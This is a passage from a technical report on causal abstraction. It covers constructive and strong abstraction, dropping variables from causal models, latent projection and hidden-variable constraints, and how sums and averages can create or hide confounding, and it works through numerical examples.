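In all three examples, two high-level variables depend on the same part of the low-level model (the mass, the corridor lamp, or the pixels in the upper-left quarter). Constructive abstraction rules this out by requiring a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable is a function of its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. An additional group, which may be empty, contains the low-level variables that the high-level model leaves out.

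The count of lit bulbs meets this definition, with {B₁, B₂} as the group for N and {L} as the group for L. Total cholesterol does not meet it, even though LDL and HDL form a separate group, because setting the total is an ambiguous intervention. Constructive abstraction rules these out by requiring every way of setting a group to a given high-level value to have the same high-level consequences.

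The definition also applies to the election with 99 voters, where changing one vote had no high-level counterpart. Setting all 33 votes in a group does have one, because it fixes the group's total. Lorenz and Tull work through this case and confirm that the three totals form a constructive abstraction. Their high-level model simplifies less than it appears to, because the noise for each group still specifies how each of its 33 members would respond to the advertisements.

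Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common form in practice. They say it covers all three of Rubenstein and colleagues' example simplifications: dropping variables, averaging groups, and keeping only the settled state of a process. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) adopts it for neural networks, whose deterministic equations allow simpler notation. Beckers and Halpern still keep the weaker definitions, because a strict standard would rule out the energy model even for someone who only ever sets velocity, height and mass together.

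### Does strong abstraction imply constructive abstraction?

Beckers and Halpern conjecture, without proof, that every strong τ-abstraction is also a constructive τ-abstraction, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions". If the conjecture were true, requiring every high-level intervention to correspond to a low-level one would imply that each high-level variable depends on its own separate group of low-level variables.

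John Wentworth doubts it in an online review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. He first used the example of a fluid made of particles. A fluid model describes the density of mass and momentum at each place, and which particles contribute to each density depends on their positions, so no fixed grouping of particles could match the fluid model's variables. He later withdrew the example because the fluid model is not a τ-abstraction of the particle model, and concluded that τ-abstraction applies more narrowly than he had thought.

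A likely reason is that two arrangements of particles can have the same densities now but different ones later, while a τ-abstraction must be right in every context. The same requirement would exclude the temperature and pressure of a gas, which obey simple laws for nearly all, but not all, arrangements of molecules. Exact transformations are less strict here because they only need to match distributions.

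Wentworth's replacement example scrambles a set of variables. The low-level model has variables X₁ to Xₙ, a random permutation σ, and outputs Y₁ to Yₙ, where each Yᵢ depends on the X that σ assigns to it and on its own noise. The high-level model contains the same outputs in their unscrambled order. Because σ affects the position of every output, the outputs do not form separate groups. A commenter on the review reported that all of their attempts at a counterexample either contained cycles or were not strong abstractions.

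As Wentworth states the example, its high-level model is not a τ-abstraction. The recipe equates changing σ with doing nothing, but changing σ changes which noise term ends up in which unscrambled output. The distributions stay the same because the noise terms are interchangeable, but the outcome in a particular context changes.

Removing the outputs' noise eliminates the gap. Suppose two displays, Y₁ and Y₂, show the temperatures X₁ and X₂ of two tanks. The wiring W is either straight (Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = X₂) or crossed (Y₁ = X₂ and Y₂ = X₁). The high-level model keeps the temperatures and has a reading for each tank, Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = X₂. The state map takes Z₁ from the display wired to the first tank and Z₂ from the other.

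- Changing the wiring alone maps to doing nothing, and indeed it affects neither tank's reading.
- Crossing the wires and setting Y₂ to y maps to do(Z₁ = y). At both levels, the second tank's reading stays correct.
- Setting Y₁ alone has no counterpart, because it could change either tank's reading.
- Setting both displays to y maps to do(Z₁ = y, Z₂ = y), whatever the wiring.

Interventions on the temperatures carry over unchanged, and every high-level intervention has a low-level version. The two levels agree in every context, so this is a strong abstraction. It is not constructive under the same τ, because both readings depend on W, Y₁ and Y₂. The conjecture therefore does not hold for all strong τ-abstractions. It could hold only under a technical condition that excludes cases like this one, and whether a natural condition would do so appears to be an open question.

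For a fixed wiring, the readings do have separate groups. Wentworth suggests weakening the definition along these lines, by letting the grouping depend on the values of the low-level variables. Lorenz and Tull (2026) still distinguish strong from constructive abstraction, though they use a weaker definition of strong abstraction. It must cover every high-level intervention and map the empty intervention to itself, but ω is not otherwise computed from τ.

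### Agreement between graphs and agreement between functions

All these definitions compare the values that two models produce. Other work compares their causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those whose equations use it. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) examines how the two approaches are related.

On the graphical side, they start from cluster graphs. To build one, they sort the low-level variables into groups and draw an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. Groups that share a source of confounding get a separate mark. The resulting graph must have no cycles. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, they cannot put A and C in one group and B in another.

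Such a graph is consistent with the original if every equality and inequality it implies between distributions also holds among the grouped variables. For example, an arrow from X to Y without confounding implies that observing X and setting X lead to the same prediction for Y. A researcher can then use the grouped graph to work out which effects can be estimated from observational data, without specifying any equations.

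On the functional side, each group also has a function that maps its members' values to a high-level value. Intervening and then mapping to the high level must give the same result as mapping first and then intervening. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that this type of abstraction is equivalent to constructive abstraction if every low-level state arises from some setting of the noise. They also prove that it matches cluster graphs exactly, provided that no variable is left out and every group's function is bijective.

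Bijectivity is a severe restriction because each setting of a group of variables must have its own high-level value. A group of two bulbs, for example, must keep all four combinations and cannot be reduced to a count of the lit bulbs. The exact match therefore covers regrouped variables but excludes sums and averages.

In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, Y = X × Z, where X is 1 or 2 and Z is any odd number. The high-level model keeps X and Z but records only whether Y is odd or even. Since Z is always odd, Y is odd when X = 1 and even when X = 2, whatever Z is. The functions agree under every intervention, but the high-level model has no arrow from Z to Y, while the cluster graph would include one. The reverse error cannot occur, because in a consistent abstraction of this type every high-level arrow reflects a low-level one.

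For groups whose functions discard information, the cluster graph is a safe starting point but may contain unnecessary arrows. Schooltink and Zennaro extend the method to graphs that omit some variables, adding rules to preserve the confounding these omissions create.

Whether losing a causal arrow is a fault depends on the purpose of the simplification. Zennaro contrasts two definitions from category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. Rischel's 2020 definition maps variables to variables and values to values but places no condition on the arrows. Otsuka and Saigo's 2022 definition requires a map between the graphs that preserves the direction of causes and never drops an arrow arbitrarily. Zennaro observes that the looser definition may suit a model that deliberately ignores weak effects.

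### Agreement mechanism by mechanism

Lorenz and Tull also use category theory, but they translate interventions from the high level to the low level rather than mapping each specific low-level action up. They start with a high-level question that leaves the variable's value open, such as "What happens if someone sets N?", and translate it into a question about the corresponding group of low-level variables, "What happens if someone sets B₁ and B₂?"

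A constructive abstraction has to satisfy one equation for each set S of high-level variables. Setting the low-level groups that belong to S and then mapping the outcome up with τ must give the same result as mapping the chosen values up and then setting S. The intervention map follows from τ, since setting the groups to values s corresponds to setting S to τ(s). In category theory, a τ that satisfies these equations is called a natural transformation.

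This approach led to a stricter requirement, mechanism-level abstraction, which compares the models one equation at a time. For each high-level variable, two computations must give the same result when they start from the same values of the low-level groups that directly influence it. The first maps those values up and applies the high-level equation. The second runs the corresponding part of the low-level model and maps its result up.

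The election passes checks of this kind. Computing a group's 33 votes from the advertisements and then adding them gives the same number as the equation for the group's total. Checking whether the count of all 99 votes exceeds 49 gives the same winner as checking whether the sum of the three group totals does.

An abstraction that agrees at this level explains where each high-level equation comes from and can be checked piece by piece. With ten high-level variables, for example, one compares ten equations, whereas constructive abstraction imposes a condition for each of up to 1,024 sets of variables. Lorenz and Tull prove that the stricter requirement amounts to certain conditions on how one groups the low-level variables. They leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy these conditions.

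### Which definitions preserve counterfactuals

Counterfactual questions hold the noise fixed, so preserving their answers depends on the function c from low-level to high-level contexts. This function maps each low-level context to a single high-level context that gives the right outcome under every allowed intervention. Uniform transformations require such a function, and so do τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's definitions. Exact transformations do not, which is why they allowed the two drug models to disagree about individual patients.

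This guarantees correct counterfactual probabilities only if the high-level noise has the distribution that c produces. Suppose both levels use the same equations, and the noise determines whether a patient recovers with the drug and whether they recover without it. If half the low-level patients always recover and half never do, while half the high-level patients recover only with the drug and half only without it, the recovery rate is 1/2 at both levels, with or without the drug. But the low-level model implies that a patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it too, and the high-level model implies that they would not.

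Lorenz and Tull classify constructive abstraction as preserving only interventional answers. The difference comes from how they treat noise. Their equations can be probabilistic, so one can absorb the noise into them and say only that a patient recovers with probability 1/2 whether or not the patient takes the drug. The two drug models then become the same model. When Lorenz and Tull instead treat the noise terms as inputs, as they do for the election, the two levels have to agree for each setting of the noise.

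Their counterfactual abstraction adds the requirement that the models match on the joint distribution of outcomes under several interventions that share the same noise. A patient's outcomes with and without the drug are always the same in the first drug model and always opposite in the second, so the pair fails this requirement.

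## Dropping variables from a causal model

The easiest way to simplify a causal model is to leave out some of its variables, which is called marginalisation. The state map τ deletes the entries for those variables. The reduced model is useful if it is an exact transformation of the original, meaning that it gives the right distribution for the remaining variables under every allowed intervention.

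Rubenstein and colleagues prove two theorems about when such a model exists:

- One can always drop variables that have no children, meaning variables that no equation uses as an input.
- In a model without cycles, one can also drop any variables that no allowed intervention sets.

### Dropping effects and intermediate steps

Let X be the dose of a drug, M its concentration in the blood, Y the resulting fall in blood pressure, and S a dizziness score:

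- X = E_X
- M = 3X + E_M
- Y = 2M + E_Y
- S = Y + E_S

The noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. No other equation uses S, so we can delete its equation and noise term without changing the solution for X, M and Y. This works even if some allowed interventions set S. The intervention map ω removes any setting of S, so do(S = 0) becomes no intervention, and do(X = 1, S = 0) becomes do(X = 1). With S gone, Y has no children either, so someone interested only in X and M could drop Y next. A modeller can repeat this step in a model without cycles to remove everything downstream of the variables of interest.

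M does have a child, so dropping it requires the second theorem. The proof substitutes the equation for M wherever M appears:

Y = 2(3X + E_M) + E_Y = 6X + (2E_M + E_Y)

The coefficient of X is now 6, and the new noise term has variance 4 + 1 = 5. Raising the dose by one unit increases the mean of Y by 6 in both models. Here ω leaves every intervention unchanged, because none of them sets M.

The theorem no longer applies if someone can set M directly, for example with an infusion that holds the concentration at m. Then Y = 2m + E_Y, whatever the dose. X and Y both still vary, so in a model over X and Y this action could only correspond to no intervention. But without intervention, Y rises with X. Dropping M therefore means giving up questions about do(M = m). We also cannot tell from the reduced model whether the dose acts through the blood concentration or by some other route with the same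 total effect.

### Common causes and correlated noise

The second theorem also covers common causes, provided that no allowed intervention sets them. Let X now be how much a person exercises, Y their fitness, and L their underlying health, all measured as deviations from the average:

- X = L + E₁
- Y = X + L + E₂

L, E₁ and E₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. To drop L, we absorb it into the noise by defining N₁ = L + E₁ and N₂ = L + E₂. This gives X = N₁ and Y = X + N₂. The new noise terms each have variance 2. Because both contain L, their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/2.

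Under do(X = x), Y equals x + N₂ and has mean x, so the causal slope is 1. Someone who only observes X and Y and fits a line gets a different slope:

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = (Var(X) + Cov(N₁, N₂)) / Var(X) = (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

The observed slope is steeper because people who exercise more tended to be healthier to begin with. The reduced model reproduces both slopes as long as it keeps the correlation between N₁ and N₂.

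No acyclic model with independent noise terms can do this. If its arrow ran from X to Y, then observing X = x and setting X = x would give the same mean for Y, but here the mean is 1.5x when X is observed and x when X is set. If the arrow ran from Y to X, or if there were no arrow, setting X would not affect Y. The second theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues therefore holds only because they allow dependent noise.

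Observations of X and Y alone may not reveal the correlation. If all the noise is normally distributed, the model Y = 1.5X + N, where N has variance 1.5 and is independent of X, gives the same observational distribution. Learning that the causal slope is 1 requires an experiment or further knowledge about the system.

### Recording dropped variables in a graph

A causal graph can show shared noise with a two-headed arrow, as in X ↔ Y. The standard procedure for finding these arrows is latent projection, which Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, traces to Pearl and Thomas Verma. It produces a graph of the remaining variables using two rules:

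- Draw an arrow from A to B if the original graph has a directed path from A to B with only dropped variables in between.
- Draw a two-headed arrow between A and B if some dropped variable has directed paths to both, with only dropped variables in between.

Dropping the blood concentration M leaves X → Y, while dropping underlying health leaves both X → Y and X ↔ Y. Dropping a single variable can also produce both kinds of arrow. Suppose that M also affects nausea Z, with Z = M + E_Z. Without M, the equations are Y = 6X + 2E_M + E_Y and Z = 3X + E_M + E_Z. The graph has arrows from X to Y and from X to Z, and a two-headed arrow between Y and Z because both depend on E_M.

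Evans proves that one can drop the variables in any order and get the same final graph. To represent an intervention, one removes every arrow with a head at the variable being set, including two-headed arrows. The result is the same whether one does this before or after projecting. In the exercise example, do(X = x) removes X ↔ Y but leaves X → Y, so the remaining association is purely causal.

The projected graph shows which variables an intervention could affect and which pairs could be confounded. It also implies some independences. In A ↔ C ↔ B, for instance, C shares one hidden cause with A and a separate one with B, so A and B are independent. Evans shows that this independence is the only restriction the graph places on the joint distribution of A, B and C.

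The graph does not show the size or sign of an effect, and an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Bongers and colleagues give an example that amounts to B = A − C with C = A. Dropping C leaves B = 0, because the direct effect of A cancels the effect through C, but latent projection still draws an arrow from A to B.

### Constraints that are not conditional independences

Hidden variables can also leave traces in the data that no statement of conditional independence describes. In an example from Evans, the graph is A → B → C → D, and a hidden variable U influences both B and D. One can picture A as the dose of a first treatment, B as a symptom measured afterwards, C as the dose of a second treatment that the doctor chooses from the symptom alone, and D as a later outcome. U is the patient's general health. A linear version is:

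- A = E_A
- B = A + U + E_B
- C = B + E_C
- D = C + U + E_D

Let U and the noise terms be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A and D are dependent given B and C, even though A affects D only through B and C. If two patients have the same value of B, the one with the higher A probably has the lower U. The best estimate of U from A = a and B = b is (b − a)/2, so the mean of D given A, B and C is c + (b − a)/2, which depends on a.

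The dependence disappears if we average over b in a particular way. When A = a, the mean of B is also a, so averaging c + (b − a)/2 over the values that B takes for that a gives c. In general, for discrete variables, the quantity

Σ_b P(b | a) × P(d | a, b, c)

does not depend on a. It is the probability of D = d for patients with A = a if someone sets C to c, which cuts the only route from A to D. If A also had a direct effect of size k on D, the average in the linear example would be c + ka. An analyst can therefore check for a direct effect without measuring U.

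Evans credits this result to James Robins's work in 1986. It is called a Verma constraint because Verma and Pearl introduced it to computer science. The usual rules for reading conditional independences from a graph do not yield this constraint, but more elaborate rules, called the nested Markov property, yield it from the same graph with its two-headed arrow B ↔ D. For discrete variables, these more elaborate rules yield every constraint that is an equation.

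### When two-headed arrows are not enough

Other constraints are inequalities, and the graph can contain too little information to determine them. Suppose three lamps are always in the same state, all on half the time and all off half the time. One hidden switch connected to all three lamps could explain this, but three independent hidden switches, each connected to a different pair of lamps, could not.

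Latent projection gives the same graph in both cases, with a two-headed arrow between every pair of lamps. Yet three pairwise switches could not produce this behaviour, even if each lamp combined its two signals in a complicated way or had its own source of noise. Given the state of the switch that lamps 1 and 2 share, the two lamps are independent, so they can agree every time only if that switch alone determines both of their states. By the same argument, the switch that lamps 1 and 3 share must alone determine the state of lamp 1. But these two switches are independent, so lamp 1 could never change.

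Evans therefore replaces two-headed arrows with edges that can each join any number of variables, and draws one edge for each hidden common cause. A single edge joins all three lamps in the first case, and three edges join pairs of lamps in the second. The number of such graphs stays finite however many variables the modeller drops, because the modeller can treat every hidden variable as having no causes of its own and ignore any whose effects are all effects of another hidden variable.

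Adding more kinds of ordinary edge would not solve the problem. Twenty variables make 190 pairs, so k kinds of edge can form at most 2^(190k) graphs. Evans's bound implies at least 2^184,756 different patterns of hidden common causes for 20 variables, each with its own constraints. Distinguishing them would require more than 970 kinds of edge, and that number grows with the number of variables.

The missing information may not matter to someone interested only in the effects of interventions. If someone sets one lamp, the other two still share a hidden cause in both cases, so the graphs differ only in which distributions they allow when nobody intervenes. Evans also gives a pair of graphs with different hidden causes that no observation or intervention on the variables can tell apart. But if two graphs differ in their ordinary arrows, they allow different sets of distributions under at least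 one intervention.

Even the richer graphs can be hard to use. With three variables there are 48 of them, up to relabelling, and they fall into 8 classes, where graphs in the same class impose the same observational constraints. With four variables, Evans could not determine whether certain graphs impose any constraints. These difficulties affect what one can infer from a graph but not the marginalisation theorems, because the reduced equations keep the full joint distribution of the noise and so satisfy every constraint automatically.

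### Dropping variables from models with cycles

The substitution used in the second theorem can fail when there are feedback loops, because the equation for a dropped variable may then have no solution or several. *Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) gives the example of feedback between supply, demand and price. *Foundations of structural causal models with cycles and latent variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the work on cyclic models discussed earlier, gives the general theory.

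Bongers and colleagues require the equations for the dropped variables to have exactly one solution for every setting of the remaining variables and almost every setting of the noise. The remaining variables and the noise then determine the dropped variables, so we can substitute the solution into the other equations. For example, let U = V + E and V = U/2. These variables influence each other, but the only solution is U = 2E and V = E. We can therefore drop both, replacing U with 2E and V with E in the other equations.

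Interventions on the remaining variables do not change the equations for the dropped ones. Intervening before dropping them therefore gives the same result as intervening after, so the original and reduced models give the same distribution over the remaining variables under every such intervention. They also give the same counterfactuals for those variables, since the reduced model uses the same noise.

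The condition fails in the cyclic model from the start of the report, A = B, B = A + C and C = A − E. We can drop A by substituting B for it, which leaves:

- B = B + C
- C = B − E

Now we cannot drop B, because its equation has no solution if C is not 0, and every value of B is a solution if C is 0. No other method would work either, because the original model has no solution under do(C = 1), while any model that contains only C has the solution C = 1. But if the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, C is always 0, and the single equation C = 0 describes it correctly.

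The condition is sufficient but not necessary, even when all interventions on the remaining variables are allowed. Bongers and colleagues add an isolated variable D, with the equation D = D, to a simple chain. Any value of D is a solution, so D violates the condition, but dropping it is safe because no other equation uses it.

Cycles can also make latent projection misleading. Another of their examples has these equations:

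- A = 1 if B = C, and A = A + 1 otherwise
- B = B
- C = E
- D = B

Since A = A + 1 is impossible, the equation for A has a solution only if B = C. The equations for A and B together have exactly one solution for each value of C, which is A = 1 and B = C. Dropping A and B gives D = C, so setting C changes D. But the original graph has no directed path from C to D, because its arrows run from B and C to A and from B to D. Latent projection would therefore leave out the arrow from C to D that the reduced model requires.

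Bongers and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the uniqueness condition also holds for each dropped variable taken together with its ancestors among the dropped variables. The example fails this condition because B has no such ancestors and its equation, B = B, does not have a unique solution. A stronger requirement is that every subset of the variables satisfies the uniqueness condition. Models that meet it, which Mooij lists as simple structural causal models, include all acyclic models and some cyclic ones. Dropping or intervening on any of their variables produces another simple model.

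## When sums and averages can act as causes

In a model without cycles, one can always drop a variable that no allowed intervention sets. Aggregation, which replaces a group of variables with one function of them, such as their sum or average, is not guaranteed to work. A sum does not show how much each member of the group contributes, which matters whenever the members have different effects.

### The column-sum theorem

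Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages form an exact high-level model in one linear case. The low-level model has n causes, W₁ to Wₙ, and m effects, Z₁ to Zₘ:

- Wⱼ = Eⱼ for each cause j
- Zᵢ = Aᵢ₁W₁ + … + AᵢₙWₙ + Fᵢ for each effect i

The entry Aᵢⱼ of the matrix A is the effect of one unit of Wⱼ on Zᵢ, so the sum of column j is the total that one unit of Wⱼ adds to the Zs. The theorem requires every column to have the same sum, a, but each Wⱼ may spread that total differently across the Zs.

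To derive the high-level equation, we add up the equations for the Zs and collect the terms for each W:

Z₁ + … + Zₘ = a(W₁ + … + Wₙ) + (F₁ + … + Fₘ)

Let Ŵ, Ẑ and F̂ be the averages. The three sums are then mẐ, nŴ and mF̂, and dividing by m gives

Ẑ = (an/m)Ŵ + F̂

Only the average of the Ws appears in this equation, so it holds for any individual values that have that average. The other high-level equation is Ŵ = Ê, where Ê is the average of the Eⱼ.

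The 2017 text gives the coefficient as a/m in both the theorem and its proof. The proof replaces the sum of the Ws with their average but does not multiply by n. Beckers and Halpern give the coefficient as an/m when they restate the example, which matches the derivation above.

For a check, suppose two taps fill two tanks, and each tap delivers two litres a minute. The first tap's water divides equally between the tanks, and the second tap's water all goes into the second tank. If Wⱼ is the number of minutes that tap j is open and Zᵢ is the water in tank i, then A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and both columns sum to 2. The coefficient is 2 × 2/2 = 2. Leaving out the noise, three ways of opening the taps for an average of one minute give the same average amount of water:

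| W₁ | W₂ | Z₁ | Z₂ | Ŵ | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The printed coefficient, a/m = 1, would give an average of one litre. With a third tap of the same strength, the correct coefficient would be 2 × 3/2 = 3, because three taps, each open for a minute, deliver six litres in total to two tanks. If the macro-variables are sums instead of averages, the coefficient is a.

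The noise can have any joint distribution. If dry weather makes people open the taps for longer and also increases evaporation from the tanks, then the Es and Fs are dependent. The averages Ê and F̂ are then generally dependent too, so the high-level model is also confounded.

### Why interventions must set whole groups

The theorem allows four kinds of intervention: doing nothing, setting all the Ws, setting all the Zs, and setting both groups. The intervention map ω replaces the chosen values with their averages.

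Suppose someone instead opens the first tap for exactly one minute and leaves the second to chance. Both macro-variables still vary, as they do when someone removes a single light bulb, so the action could only correspond to doing nothing at the high level. But if E₁ and E₂ are independent with variance 1, Ŵ has variance 1/2 when nobody intervenes and 1/4 when someone fixes the first tap, so the action has no high-level counterpart.

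When the variables can be any real number, Beckers and Halpern's recipe for computing ω from the state map assigns counterparts to more than the four kinds of intervention in the theorem, although they state that it covers exactly those four. Fixing W₁, for example, leaves every value of Ŵ possible because W₂ can make up the difference, so the recipe gives it the same counterpart as doing nothing. But the two have different effects, as the variances show. The averages are therefore a τ-abstraction for the four kinds of intervention but not a strong abstraction, which must cover every intervention to which the recipe assigns a counterpart.

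### When no high-level model can exist

If the column sums differ, the averages no longer work for this list of interventions. Suppose the first tap delivers one litre a minute and the second delivers three. Opening the first tap for two minutes delivers two litres, and opening the second for two minutes delivers six, although Ŵ is 1 in both cases.

The general argument does not depend on linearity. Two allowed low-level interventions can give a macro-variable the same value v but lead to different distributions for a second macro-variable downstream. Both correspond to setting the first macro-variable to v. A high-level model has only one distribution under that intervention, so it cannot match both low-level results. More data or a more flexible equation would not help, because the macro-variable does not distinguish the two cases. This is why total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart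 disease.

*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1, Y₁ = α₁X₁ and Y₂ = α₂X₂. Setting (X₁, X₂) to either (1, 0) or (0, 1) makes the sum of the Xs equal 1, but the sum of the Ys is α₁ in the first case and α₂ in the second, so a macro-model exists only if α₁ = α₂.

If ω need not follow from the state map, the distributions can be made to match. Because this example has no noise, one could translate the first intervention as setting the two sums to 1 and α₁, and the second as setting them to 1 and α₂. But the model would then predict nothing, because the effect would be part of the intervention. This translation fails if the list also contains interventions that set the Ys after the Xs, because setting the Ys to a different total would contradict the translation of the first step and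 so violate the order condition on ω.

One remedy is to choose a different macro-variable. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), for example, groups low-level states that have the same effect. But people often want to reason about a total that already exists, such as national income or employment. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) connects this problem to the economic literature on aggregation bias, which goes back to work by Henri Theil in 1954. According to that literature, an aggregate has a meaningful causal effect only if its relation to its components satisfies tight constraints.

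### When even the direction of causation is ambiguous

In the examples so far, the cause clearly comes before the effect, and only the size of the effect is ambiguous. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give an example in which the direction is ambiguous too. It has four variables and two separate causal links:

- Y₁ = X₁
- X₂ = Y₂

Suppose two towns each have a price level X and a wage level Y. Prices determine wages in the first town, and wages determine prices in the second. Let X̄ and Ȳ be the averages across the towns. The table shows how these averages change when someone raises one of the four variables by two units.

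| Variable raised by 2 | Change in X̄ | Change in Ȳ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Y₁ | 0 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Y₂ | 1 | 1 |

Someone who can act only in the first town finds that changing average prices (X̄) changes average wages (Ȳ) but not vice versa, and concludes that X̄ causes Ȳ. Someone who can act only in the second town concludes the opposite, on equally good evidence. Observation cannot settle the disagreement, because both averages equal (X₁ + Y₂)/2 when nobody intervenes.

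Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction between such averages depends on the available actions as well as on the system. They propose listing the elementary actions first, then defining X as a cause of Y if every action on the list changes either the distribution of X or the relation between X and Y, but not both. In the first town, raising X₁ changes only the distribution of X̄, since the averages remain equal, and raising Y₁ changes only the relation between X̄ and Ȳ. The definition therefore gives X̄ → Ȳ there and Ȳ → X̄ in the second town. If all four actions are on the list, it gives neither direction, because raising X₂ changes both X̄ and its relation to Ȳ.

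The same problem affects everyday quantities. Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask whether today's outdoor temperature influences tomorrow's. On an ordinary day, the small volume of air around the sensor is at nearly the same temperature as the region's mean. Warming only that air would have a negligible effect on tomorrow's temperature, but warming the whole region would have a large one.

### How aggregation can create or hide confounding

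Zhu and colleagues show that aggregation can also make it unclear whether a relation is confounded. Their main example has two identical shops, A and B, that each sell two products. The numbers here are illustrative. The products cost 1 and 3. Their sales, X₁ and X₂, are measured as deviations from an average week, and are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The owners want to know how total sales, X̄ = X₁ + X₂, affect revenue, Ȳ = X₁ + 3X₂.

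A line fitted to ordinary weeks has a slope of 2, since a week with one extra sale has, on average, half a unit more of each product. The owners then run experiments:

- Owner A sets total sales to x by choosing at random among the combinations that occur in ordinary weeks with that total. Mean revenue is 2x, as the line predicts.
- Owner B lets product 1 sell as usual and adjusts the advertising for product 2 until the total reaches x. Revenue is then X₁ + 3(x − X₁) = 3x − 2X₁, which has mean 3x.

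Owner A finds that the observed and experimental slopes agree and concludes that the relation is unconfounded. Owner B finds an experimental slope of 3 but an observed slope of 2, and concludes that a hidden factor influences both sales and revenue. But the detailed model has no such factor, because the two products sell independently and revenue depends only on their sales.

Each owner's conclusion corresponds to a different way of writing the same revenue:

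- Owner A: Ȳ = 2X̄ + (X₂ − X₁)
- Owner B: Ȳ = 3X̄ − 2X₁

Both equations hold every week. In the first, the remaining term is independent of X̄, so it acts like ordinary noise. In the second, the remaining term is correlated with X̄, like the shared noise that appears when a model omits a common cause. The equation that describes an experiment depends on what the experimenter leaves alone while changing the total. Owner B leaves X₁ alone, and X₁ tends to be high in weeks when the total is high.

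Zhu and colleagues therefore define two macro-variables as confounded, relative to a way of intervening, if observing X̄ = x and setting X̄ = x lead to different distributions for Ȳ. An analyst who sees only the totals could not distinguish this kind of confounding from a real hidden cause, which could have produced exactly owner B's results. One could still object to the word, since nothing in the shop is a common cause, and say instead that owner B carried out an ambiguous intervention in an unusual way.

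Some interventions that look confounded are easy to interpret. Suppose the company starts selling in a second country where customers have similar tastes. Sales of every product rise by the same percentage, so the average price per item stays constant and revenue is total sales times that price. In ordinary weeks the average price usually varies with total sales, so the fitted line would mispredict the effect of the expansion.

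The reverse can also happen, so that a confounded low-level model looks unconfounded after aggregation. Zhu and colleagues describe a promotion in which everyone who buys an item at a reduced price also buys one at full price. Suppose that the reduced price is 1 for both products and the full prices are 2 and 4. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the reduced-price sales, again independent and normal with variance 1 and measured as deviations from the average. In ordinary weeks, full-price sales are X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = Z₂, and revenue is

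Ȳ = 2X₁ + 4X₂ + Z₁ + Z₂

The promotion confounds the relation between full-price sales and revenue for each product. An extra full-price sale of product 1 adds 2 to revenue, but revenue is 3 higher in weeks with one more such sale, because a reduced-price sale comes with it. For product 2, the figures are 4 and 5.

A line fitted to total full-price sales and revenue has a slope of 4, and revenue varies around it with variance 2. Suppose the owner sets total full-price sales to x without changing the promotion, by keeping product 1 at its average and making the whole change in product 2. Revenue is then 4x + Z₁ + Z₂, which has mean 4x and variance 2, the same distribution as in ordinary weeks with that total. The relation between the totals looks unconfounded only because changing just the more expensive product makes up for the missing promotional revenue that accompanies high sales in ordinary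 weeks. If the owner divided the change equally between the products, the slope would be 3.

The cancellation requires unequal prices. If both full prices were 3, every way of adding a full-price sale would add 3, while the fitted slope would still be 4. For linear models with normal noise, Zhu and colleagues prove that, when prices differ, some way of intervening hides the confounding if and only if revenue at a given sales total varies at least as much as promotional revenue does. The example meets this condition because both variances are 2. Zhu and colleagues also prove that such cancellations exist for variables with finitely many values, given enough aggregation. These proofs show that confounding can be hidden, but not how often this happens in real data.

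### Natural macro-interventions

Owner A's method is the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose. A natural macro-intervention sets the macro-variable to x and gives the low-level variables the same distribution that they have when the macro-variable happens to equal x. If the low-level causes X and effects Y are unconfounded, then setting X to particular values has the same effect as observing them. Averaging over the natural mixture of values therefore gives

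P(Ȳ | do(X̄ = x)) = Σ P(Ȳ | X = v) × P(X = v | X̄ = x) = P(Ȳ | X̄ = x)

where the sum runs over all low-level values v. The observed relation between the totals then correctly predicts the effect of the intervention.

This approach is attractive because it requires little knowledge. A retailer with thousands of kinds of shampoo doesn't need to know how each one contributes to revenue, only that no hidden factor influences both sales and revenue. But the retailer must make sales follow the natural mixture. Zhu and colleagues suggest drawing a target for each product from the observed distribution and making sales match it, though they acknowledge that this could be costly. A simpler option is to shift every product's sales by a fixed amount. In the two-product shop, adding half a unit to each product's sales raises revenue by 2, which matches the slope for owner A.

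The result also depends on the population. If the variance of product 1's sales rose to 3, most of the variation in total sales would come from the cheaper product. The fitted slope, and therefore the effect of a natural macro-intervention, would fall from 2 to (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/4 = 1.5, although neither price had changed. A slope estimated in one region or decade may therefore be wrong for another, even if every low-level mechanism is the same in both.

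In physics, the natural mixture can arise on its own. Zhu and colleagues point out that the molecules of a gas in equilibrium have the same distribution over the arrangements compatible with a given pressure or volume, whether someone set that value or only measured it. This helps explain why macro-variables work so well for gases. A shop or an economy has no comparable process to restore the usual mixture after an intervention.

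Even when X affects Z only through Y, the macro-variables X̄, Ȳ and Z̄ may not form the same causal chain. For instance, an advertising campaign might persuade customers to switch from a cheap product to an expensive one. The total number of units sold stays the same but revenue rises, so a model of the totals needs a direct arrow from the campaign to revenue. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under natural macro-interventions, the macro-level chain is valid if X̄ and Z̄ are independent given Ȳ. An analyst can check this condition from the macro-variables alone.

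### Is it enough to restrict the interventions?

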